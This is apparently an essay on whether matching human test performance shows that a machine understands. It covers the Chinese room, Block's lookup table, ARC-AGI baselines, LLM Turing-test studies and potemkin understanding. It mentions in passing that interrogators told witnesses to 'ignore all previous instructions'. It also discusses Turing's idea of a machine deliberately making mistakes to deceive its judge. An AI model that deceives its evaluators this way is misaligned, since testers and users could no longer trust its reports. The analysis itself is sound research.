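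He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and the two sets of answers look equally good to the people outside. But he understands only the English stories.

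Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The man in the room runs the whole program without understanding Chinese, and no computer as such "has anything the man does not have", as Searle wrote in a later restatement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He also allows that people might one day build a device with the same causal powers as a brain. The device would understand because of those powers, not because of any program it ran.

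Searle also argues against premise 4, but his conclusion covers every program, however it works. Block objects only to one very crude process and leaves open that a better program might be intelligent. A supporter of the human standard could try to satisfy Block by requiring that the machine not simply look up its replies, but no condition on the program would satisfy Searle.

Searle considers the other minds reply, which applies the argument from fairness to speakers of Chinese and relies on premise 2. He answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. The Chinese room is supposed to show that what he attributes must be more than a program and its output. He can therefore accept premise 2 and still reject premise 4.

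This is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding consists in behaviour. It doesn't explain why the same behaviour should count as evidence of understanding in a neighbour but not in a computer. Searle explains this elsewhere in the paper. He says he would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide range of situations and he knew nothing more about it, but he would change his mind on learning that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. So his reason for treating the neighbour and the computer differently assumes he has already shown that programs don't produce understanding, and the Chinese room thought experiment has to establish that on its own.

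According to the systems reply to the Chinese room argument, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle responds by having the man memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man now contains the entire system, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't either, because everything in it is in him. Some defenders say that the man then has two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

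Searle may be wrong to infer that nothing inside the man understands Chinese just because the man doesn't. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess memorizes a chess program and works through it in his head, treating the moves as meaningless strings of letters and numbers. He would beat strong players. He couldn't say why he had sacrificed a bishop, but the reason would be somewhere in the calculation he had just done. The example shows that a process in a man's head can have features he knows nothing about, so Searle needs an argument that understanding can't be one of them. It doesn't prove that the memorized Chinese program understands anything, since good chess may not require understanding.

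The computer scientist Hector Levesque also argues that Searle's response fails. He replaces the Chinese room with one where the required conversation is much simpler and easier to analyse, and concludes that even there nothing could produce the behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system must understand. But he also gives no argument when he says that the memorized system knows nothing about hamburgers. The room is therefore a weaker counterexample than the table. Someone can agree that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster and still think that the right kind of symbol-shuffling system would understand. Block comes close to this position in a footnote, where he says that some systems in which little people manipulate the symbols are intelligent.

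### How big the table would have to be

The usual reply to Block is that his machine couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000^100 possible sequences for a conversation of only 100 words, or about 10^430. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so there are about 10^350 sequences for every atom.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and Block's programmers record only sensible conversations. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely options instead of 20,000. The count then falls to 32^100, or about 10^150, which is still 10^70 conversations for every atom.

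The tree version is smaller still because it needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only the interrogator's words multiply the branches. If the interrogator supplies 50 of the 100 words, there are about 10^75 branches, fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But 100 words take only half a minute to say. A conversation twice as long needs 10^150 branches, and an hour's talk at the same speed needs about 10^9,000. Even these figures assume that the interrogator sticks to likely sentences, which a suspicious one would not do.

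In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson stresses that the table's growth matters more than any one of these numbers. The table "works", but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each extra word from the interrogator multiplies its size by about 32, so a thousandfold improvement in storage would make room for only two more words.

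Block anticipated the objection that the machine would be too large to build. He roughly estimated that an hour's test would require 10^1500 strings. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he was attacking is about the concept of intelligence, and a claim about a concept has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones.

That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. But it gives no reason to doubt a real machine that has answered well for hours, because its answers didn't come from a table of every possible conversation. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) uses the calculation to conclude that the human mind is not a lookup table either, since humans can pass Turing's test and no table that would fit in the universe could.

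### Shieber's interactive proof

A table of all possible conversations is too big to exist, but the size reply does not rule out smaller tables. A table of the conversations that one interrogator actually has with a machine would be tiny, and a machine might pass because it had stored just those, by luck or good guesswork.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes that passing the test can't logically prove intelligence, because Block's machine is conceivable. He instead uses a method from computer science to offer a statistical proof, with a small and calculable chance of error.

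In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover about something she can't easily check herself. In Shieber's example, the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one network, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which one it was. He can work it out if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he will be wrong about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

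Shieber compares testing a machine's conversation to throwing darts at a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If someone throws darts at random and three-quarters of them land in the red, the red region is probably large, and more darts make this more certain. The board stands for all possible sequences of remarks an interrogator could make, and the red region stands for the sequences to which the machine would reply sensibly. For illustration, Shieber says that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if the red region covers at least half of the board, and that it passes the test if it replies sensibly to at least three-quarters of k randomly chosen sequences. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16).

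With 100 sequences this comes to about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula yields only about 1 in 140 million.)

The sample thus supports a conclusion about questions that were not asked. A table covering half of all possible conversations would be about as infeasible to build as one covering all of them, since half of 10^150 is still roughly 10^150.

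Shieber's assumption about physics is that no machine can store more information than the universe can hold. His first, deliberately generous estimate allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres in the accessible universe, a scale below which he says nothing could store information. The total is 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Work on quantum gravity suggests a limit of about 10^120 bits. He says this limit holds however finely matter divides, which answers Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a human head.

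At five bits per word, even 10^200 bits are too few for a conversation of more than about 140 words, which takes less than a minute. If only the interrogator's words count, the conversation has to be about twice as long, which makes little difference. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be enough to exceed that capacity. Shieber later lowered the limit on conversation length further, putting it at a few seconds in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

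These error rates apply to an ideal test in which the interrogator draws sequences at random from all possible ones. Real interrogators ask whatever occurs to them, and a designer who can predict their questions can prepare for them. Shieber notes that an interrogator who adapts her questions to earlier answers could, in theory, do much better than random sampling. That is true of a skilled interrogator, but nobody can calculate an error rate like 1 in 10^27 for an ordinary conversation.

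Shieber also describes two ways such proofs fail. First, they convince only the person asking the questions, because someone reading the transcript can't tell whether the interrogator kept to subjects the machine could handle, a trick researchers call the "cooked demo". Second, a machine can cheat if it takes two tests at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes each interrogator's messages to the other, so both are talking to a person. This is Jones's chess trick again, and it needs almost no storage, so a tester also has to make sure the machine is working alone.

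### Small machines that pass

Once he has excluded tables, Shieber also needs the premise that anything with a general capacity for sensible conversation, and without exponentially large storage, is intelligent. This is a version of the linking premise with a limit on size, and the calculations do not support it. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

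The essay *And Yet It Understands* is less careful. It compares the impossible table with GPT-3, a language model of about 800 gigabytes that OpenAI released in 2020, and asserts that no compression scheme "other than general intelligence" could make the table fit in that space.

A small machine that does the work of a huge table must have a method, but the method needn't be understanding. A pocket calculator can multiply any of about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers by using a short procedure, without storing any of the answers, yet few people think it understands arithmetic.

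Conversation is far less regular than multiplication. Perhaps the only short method for it is to keep track of what the conversation is about. If so, a small machine that passed would have at least a good part of what people mean by understanding. That seems plausible, but counting sentences can't establish it. It depends on what methods are possible and which of them actual models use, and researchers can investigate the latter by looking inside the models.

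Block thought that less demanding methods might work. His original machine never slips, whereas people misread questions, get bored and ramble, and some would complain throughout a long test. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with tricks like Eliza's and a modest number of stored conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on some vaguely imagined set of tricks. He has a point, because Block only suggests this smaller machine and never says which tricks would get it through an hour with a determined questioner.

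Block's other small machines are simulators. One computes the path of every particle in a person's body and uses this to work out what the person's fingers would type. Others do the same with neurons or psychological mechanisms. They needn't grow with the length of the conversation, since they solve the same equations repeatedly. Block suggests that they calculate what a thinker would do without thinking themselves, but he calls them only "arguably" unintelligent. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage went too far. These cases are much less convincing than the table, because a simulated brain does a great deal of processing to produce its answers.

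The size reply does not answer Searle's argument, because his rulebook can contain any program, including the smallest one that could pass. If a language model's answers in Chinese became indistinguishable from a native speaker's, the man in the room could in principle work through its calculations by hand, and he would learn no Chinese by doing so. Shieber declines to answer Searle, calling his argument an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against". Anyone who wants to answer him has to return to the systems reply and explain what the whole system has that the man lacks.

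## Which humans, and what counts as matching them

Block could stipulate that his machine's answers passed for a person's, but someone testing a real machine has to find out. The tester first has to choose which people to compare it with and what has to match, and either choice can change whether the machine passes.

### One test, several human levels

The ARC-AGI puzzles, introduced by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, show how much a human standard depends on which people are chosen. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or special knowledge, so ordinary people can attempt them without training.

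Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles for a harder second version on 407 people. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they got right. Some puzzles had more than one test grid. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles later discarded. For the final set, the paper reports 66% by grid and 75% by puzzle. Every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, so the human score is also 100%.

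A program that scored 80% would beat the average test-taker on any of these counts but fail a fifth of the puzzles that people have shown they can solve. Whether it is above or well below human level depends on whether the standard is the average test-taker or all the puzzles people can solve.

The 100% partly reflects how the designers chose the puzzles. They kept a candidate only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The figure shows that no puzzle in the set is beyond people, which is what the designers wanted to know. It is a poor measure of how good people are at puzzles of this kind, because the designers had already removed the ones that nearly everybody failed.

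Scores of this sort also rise with the number of people. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others. A single person would score about 30%, but a panel of ten would score about 97%, because all ten would fail a given puzzle only 0.7^10 of the time, or about 3%. *H-ARC* (2024) reports a similar result for real people on the original puzzles. About ten people recruited online attempted each puzzle, with three tries each, and 98.8% of the public puzzles were solved by at least one person. According to the paper, more people or more tries would probably have raised the figure.

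*H-ARC* reasonably treats the panel's score as evidence of what human intelligence can do in principle. But the score is a strange threshold for understanding, because the human standard assumes that individual people understand, and a machine held to the panel's score would have to do what no member of the panel could.

An expert baseline has a milder version of the same problem. Most people understand a weather forecast without being meteorologists. Goldstein and Stanovsky's functional understanding requires performing as well as a human expert, and verbal parity requires beating 95% of English speakers, so most people would fail either test.

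Using the average avoids this, but the average mixes people who solved a puzzle with people who didn't. Someone who never spotted the rule doesn't seem to have understood the puzzle, so a machine that matches an average of 66% has matched a mix of understanding and failure to understand. This hardly matters for simple stories and sums, where nearly everyone succeeds, but it matters a good deal for hard questions, which testers increasingly rely on because machines already do well on the easy ones.

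### How testers collect human baselines

A human baseline is the measured score of a particular group of people, so its reliability depends on how well they were measured. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the original private ARC-AGI puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues list the lack of better human data among the weaknesses of that first version. Outside researchers had tested other people on the public puzzles, but their studies could differ in participants, motivation, time limits and software.

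The same paper says that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model surpassed "the nominal human baseline" in late 2024, when it scored up to 88% on another hidden set. Both of the original testers had scored higher than that on the hidden set they were given.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) complain that a surprising number of benchmarks claim to measure humanlike performance without any human data. The designers borrow a task from psychology, decide the right answers themselves, and score the machine against them.

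*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences. That finding covers the standard as a whole, so the differences may not have been largest in the reporting of human baselines.

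### When people disagree with the answer key

Ying and colleagues had people take tests that researchers normally give to machines. They chose nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what characters in a story believe. Every question had one official answer. The team drew 30 questions at random from each benchmark and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

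The participants responded with sliders rather than by picking an option. They moved one between 0 and 100 to show, for example, how ironic a remark was, and another to show how confident they felt. The researchers then turned the slider positions into answers, so that on an irony question, any position past the midpoint counted as "ironic".

People agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average across the nine benchmarks. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%. It was lowest on judging whether a remark was supportive (45%), on stories about ambiguous social situations (53%) and on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social life (68%). The 45% is somewhat better than chance, because those questions had three possible answers and guessing would get about a third of them right. The paper describes it as below chance because it assumes that guessing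 would get half right.

In several cases the official answer seems to be at fault. One question asks how supportive it is to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 out of 100 on average, towards the supportive end. In another, Jan searches the house one night because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why. The official answer is that she "was afraid of criminals". Most participants thought that "be safe" and "secure" were also very likely, which doesn't seem to show a failure to understand.

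The team deliberately chose subjective topics, and the sliders may have created some disagreements that multiple choice would not have. People would probably dispute fewer than 30% of the answers in an arithmetic test. But on benchmarks like these nine, a machine that answered as people do would score about 70%, while one that always gave the official answer would score 100% despite differing from a typical participant on about three questions in ten.

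Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it is as accurate as people, and human-like if its answers, errors and uncertainty follow patterns similar to theirs. Many reports of machines reaching a human baseline show only that the machines are human-level. The human standard requires a machine's answers not to differ from people's, which is closer to being human-like.

### Four rules for a match

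For response matching, testers could compare total scores, the usual answer to each question, or the spread of answers across people. Suppose ten people answer four yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is always yes. Two machines each answer every question ten times. The table gives invented counts of yes answers out of ten for each question.

| Question | People | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
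| 1 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total correct | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Machine A passes if only the total score has to match people's. It fails if its usual answer to each question has to match the majority's, because it does so only on question 3. Machine B meets that second standard because it always gives the majority answer, but its total score is too high. It also fails to match the spread of people's answers, since it gives the same answer to question 3 every time, while four people in ten said no.

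The total score is the weakest of these rules as evidence of shared understanding. Two students can get the same mark in mathematics when one can do only the algebra and the other only the geometry. (Error consistency, which measures how far two systems fail on the same questions beyond what their accuracy would produce, is one way to look past the total.)

Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of answers, at least for models trained on text from large populations. A machine that answered yes 9, 8, 6 and 3 times would pass this rule and both of the others. But it might be picking each answer at random with the right odds, in which case it could contradict itself on closely related questions in a way that no person would. Ying and colleagues note that one person's errors tend to be more correlated than errors from different people. They suggest asking a model to answer as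 particular people would and building the spread from those answers.

An average of people's answers can differ from nearly every individual's answer. In a well-known photograph of a dress, some people see blue and black, others see white and gold, and most are quite sure. A machine that rated the two descriptions about equally likely would match the average response but almost no individual viewer.

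Testers can avoid this by comparing the machine with one person at a time. *Who are you?* (2026) is about a personal version of Turing's game, in which a machine tries to pass for a particular individual. According to the paper, researchers have mostly judged such personalized models by how well their survey answers or decisions in games agree with the real person's. Matching a particular person is too strict a test of understanding, because a stranger who couldn't pass for your brother might still understand everything your brother understands.

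To count as understanding, a machine's answer may only need to be one that some competent person could have given. Either reading of an ambiguous joke would then pass. The person must be competent, because otherwise the wrong answer that seven in ten people gave to question 4 would pass too. To decide which people are competent, a tester has to say, at least partly, what understanding the question involves.

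The remaining rule leaves the comparison to a judge, who has to tell the machine from a person.

### Turing tests with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiments of this kind. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human. The interrogator then judged which one was the person and gave their confidence and reasons. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. They took turns as interrogator and human witness and produced 1,023 usable games.

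The language models GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions the human players had received. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. An older model, GPT-4o, played with only the basic prompt. Eliza played as a check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine.

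| Machine | Prompt | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| Eliza | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Guessing would give a rate of 50%. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's rate, and without it neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than Eliza. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. They concede that the models could not work out how to seem human, even when told to do so.

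The result also depended on the judges. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 won 47% of its games against Prolific participants, which is close enough to chance to count as a pass. It won only 26% against the undergraduates, so it clearly failed. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang.

In the experiment, a model passed if interrogators did not pick out the human significantly more often than chance. A model could therefore pass because the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Llama 3.1 with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, or 45%. With so few games, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Eliza's poor results show that the experiment could detect a large difference, but it might have missed a small one.

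GPT-4.5 has the opposite problem. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, so its answers do differ from people's. A judge who knew about this result could choose whichever witness seemed *less* human and expect to be right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen reply that people would also win at different rates if they played against one another. That seems right, but it means "indistinguishable" has to be read as "within the range of variation among people", which is a looser standard than giving answers that don't differ from people's on any question.

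To address the worry that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen later had another 205 people from Prolific play 396 fifteen-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and Eliza in 17%.

Other teams have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran the test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make the machine easier to catch. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This is consistent with guessing, though 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the difference. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats could usually pick out the language models, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. Long messages are a fair reason to suspect a machine,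 but they have little to do with whether it understood the conversation.

### What the judges asked about

A pass is stronger evidence of understanding if the judges tried to test it, and in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games they mostly didn't. Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own examples included chess and arithmetic. Few interrogators would probably have been as persistent as the oral examiner Turing imagined.

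Interrogators gave similar reasons for their verdicts, most often citing a witness's style of language, such as a typo, or the way the conversation flowed. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that the interrogator thought any AI would know. A machine can therefore fail the test by knowing too much. Being bad at conversation can also help it pass, as when some people judged Eliza to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

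Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models were trained on a lot of text about being in love and feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. It isn't clear whether these tricks helped or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

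Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and does not fit their idea of a machine. Those ideas will change as people get used to chatbots, so the same program could pass one year and fail a few years later even though its understanding hasn't changed.

### Words, actions and internal structure

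All of these experiments compare typed words. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, ranks possible tests by how much of a person the machine has to match. At the level he calls T2, it has to match people in words over a lifetime of correspondence, rather than for five minutes. At T3 it has to match them in both words and bodily action, so it has to be a robot that can walk to the station as well as give directions there. At T4 its internal structure also has to match, down to the workings of the brain.

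Harnad favours T3. He argues that words get their meaning from a connection to the things they stand for, and that a system that handles only text has no such connection of its own. He also suspects that only a machine with T3 abilities could pass T2 for a lifetime. If he is right, a long enough correspondence would test for bodily abilities without anyone having to build a robot.

T4 seems too strict to anyone who agrees with Block that his Martians are intelligent, because it would exclude them. Choosing between T2 and T3 is harder, because researchers who think understanding needs a body will insist on T3, while those who don't will settle for T2. They have to resolve this dispute, or at least set it aside, before they can agree on a test, even though the human standard was supposed to let them avoid it.

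### Instructions and practice

A comparison can also go wrong when people and machines take the test under different conditions. People usually get instructions and some practice, while a model may get only the question. The ARC-AGI-2 participants, for example, completed a tutorial on the software before they began and could earn $5 for each puzzle they solved.

Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen on the need to test people and models under matching conditions. Lampinen looked at sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man the guards know holds are rusty", where the reader has to connect "are" with "keys" across the clauses in between. Earlier research had suggested that language models handle such sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and a good deal of training, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen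 gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

This is the distinction between competence and performance again. A model that fails without examples and succeeds with them probably had the ability all along, unless the examples gave away the answers. Ying and colleagues also mention Hu and Frank's finding that the extra demands of a task can hide what smaller language models can do.

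The test conditions can also favor the model. In their games, Jones and Bergen gave the model a persona prompt with instructions on how to seem human, but gave the human witnesses no such coaching. They wonder whether people would have equalled GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang, but they did not test this.

Testers could try to make the comparison even by giving neither humans nor models any instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation does this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small computer games with no stated rules or goals. The first level of each game is easy so that players can learn how it works, and the score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. The count leaves out a model's reasoning steps and internal retries, so a model may do much more or less work than a person who makes the same number of moves.

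Perfectly equal conditions may be impossible, since a person can't read everything a model was trained on and a model can't have a human childhood. Testers can still report the conditions on each side and check whether the result holds when those conditions are changed in reasonable ways. GPT-4.5's pass on the Turing test, for example, depended heavily on its prompt.

### Clear cases

A defender of the human standard can accept all of this and reply that a vague standard still decides clear cases. Nobody can say how many days' growth makes a beard, but we can still tell that Charles Darwin had one in old age and that a newborn doesn't. Eliza fails whether the tester compares it with students or with people from Prolific, and whether the conversation lasts five minutes or fifteen. A machine would pass on any reasonable choice of people and matching rule, at least as far as words go, if it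 matched people's scores, their usual answers and the spread of those answers, and if expert judges could not pick it out after days of questioning.

The reply is right about vagueness, so the need for choices does not make the human standard useless. But the machines people argue about fall between the extremes. GPT-4.5 passed with one prompt but failed with another against the undergraduates. A score of 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be above one human level and below another. In such cases the verdict depends on the tester's choices. The tester has to defend those choices, and the fact that people understand does not determine which ones to make.

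Most of the clear cases so far are failures, and Turing conceded that failure doesn't show that a machine cannot think. People who conclude that Eliza understands nothing rely less on its results than on knowing how simple the program is.

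## Mistakes: copying human errors and departing from them

An interrogator in the imitation game could try to identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems. People are slow at arithmetic and sometimes get it wrong, so a player that never made a mistake would soon look suspicious. Turing (1950) thought a machine could easily avoid this, because one programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

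This is good advice for winning the game, but an odd thing to reward in a test of understanding, because the machine passes by seeming worse at arithmetic than it is. A clerk and a machine might type the same wrong total, the clerk because he forgot to carry a one and the machine because it worked out the right total and then changed a digit.

Anyone who uses people as the standard has to decide whether a machine should match people's answers even when they are wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If matching includes mistakes, a machine that always says five cents fails, even though someone who understood the question would give that answer.

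If mistakes don't count, the machine passes. But the tester is then comparing its answers with correct arithmetic rather than human performance, and could have done that without asking any people.

A looser rule is to accept any answer that a competent person might give. This rule accepts "five cents", but only if we use the right answer to decide who is competent. It also doesn't help with a question that no person has ever answered correctly.

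### Measuring shared mistakes

A machine's total score doesn't show whether it fails on the same questions as people. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*, adapting it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings.

The measure treats every answer as simply right or wrong. Two systems agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, they should agree this often:

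expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency compares this with how often they actually agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 questions and each get 90 right. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they agree on 82 questions, they have only one missed question in common, and kappa is 0. If they agree on 94, they have seven in common, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Kappa is 1 if they miss exactly the same ten questions, and slightly negative if they have none in common.

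Kappa does not depend on which wrong answer each system gave. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a program mistakes it for a lorry, the two count as agreeing.

Kappa also cannot distinguish a machine that makes no mistakes from one whose mistakes are unrelated to people's, because both score 0. A perfect machine scores 0 because it agrees with a person on exactly the questions the person gets right, which is the amount of agreement the formula expects by chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore say that the measure suits only systems whose accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing.

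### Pictures that people and networks misread

Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to people and to neural networks that sort photographs into categories. In the experiments they drew on, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Ten people sorted line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat made of brickwork. The networks classified the same pictures.

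On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was only 0.068. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so they made much the same mistakes.

More accurate networks did not make more humanlike mistakes on these pictures or on the line drawings, though they did on the silhouettes.

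The kappa of 0.331 between people shows that their mistakes only partly overlap, so a human standard that required a kappa of 1 would fail nearly everybody. A machine with a kappa of about a third would match people's mistakes as well as another person does, at least on these pictures. The networks fell far short of that.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks very probably used different strategies from people. A high kappa would not have shown that the strategies were the same, since two sorting programs can work differently and always produce the same list. The networks also only classified pictures and are much older than current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how a language model would score.

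### Why a short exam works for people

Human mistakes matter even to a tester who cares only about right answers, because they are the reason exams work. An exam covers a tiny fraction of what an examiner could ask. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why people still trust the result.

The main example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one or two questions will expose the misunderstanding. People could misunderstand haikus in endless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few ways, and a good examiner writes questions that catch those.

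Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be the set of all text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus and definitions of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and agrees with f\* on all of S must have f\* itself. A person who misunderstands the concept will therefore get at least one question in S wrong.

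A language model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. For example, a model might count syllables correctly in poems about nature but not in poems about trains. It would get full marks on an exam that used only nature poems, despite lacking the correct interpretation, and no examiner would think to include poems about trains. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built, and they call the questions that such a model gets wrong potemkins.

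They state that an exam for people is a valid test of models if models can have the same set of interpretations as people. The exam is still valid if models lack some human misunderstandings, as long as they have none that people don't have.

This supports the earlier suspicion that a test which rarely passes people who lack understanding might often pass machines that lack it. It also shows that a tester who scores only for correctness loses information about the kinds of mistakes a machine makes. Full marks on a short exam are good evidence that a person understands because of the kinds of mistakes people make. A tester who knows nothing about a machine's mistakes can't assume that full marks are equally good evidence that the machine understands.

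### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that a person who can define a concept correctly can also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model defined a concept and then had to use it in three kinds of task.

- Classifying meant saying whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
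- Generating meant producing an example that met given conditions, such as a game in which certain players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do).
- Editing meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and recognized that they didn't when the researchers asked about them.

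The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is how often a model got questions about a concept wrong after defining it correctly. Where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the rate, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The last column of the table shows the rates without the doubling.

| Test | Reported rate | Share wrong or inconsistent |
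|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The last two rows come from tests in which models checked their own output, and these tests included two further models. In the first test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers asked the same model in a separate conversation whether that output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

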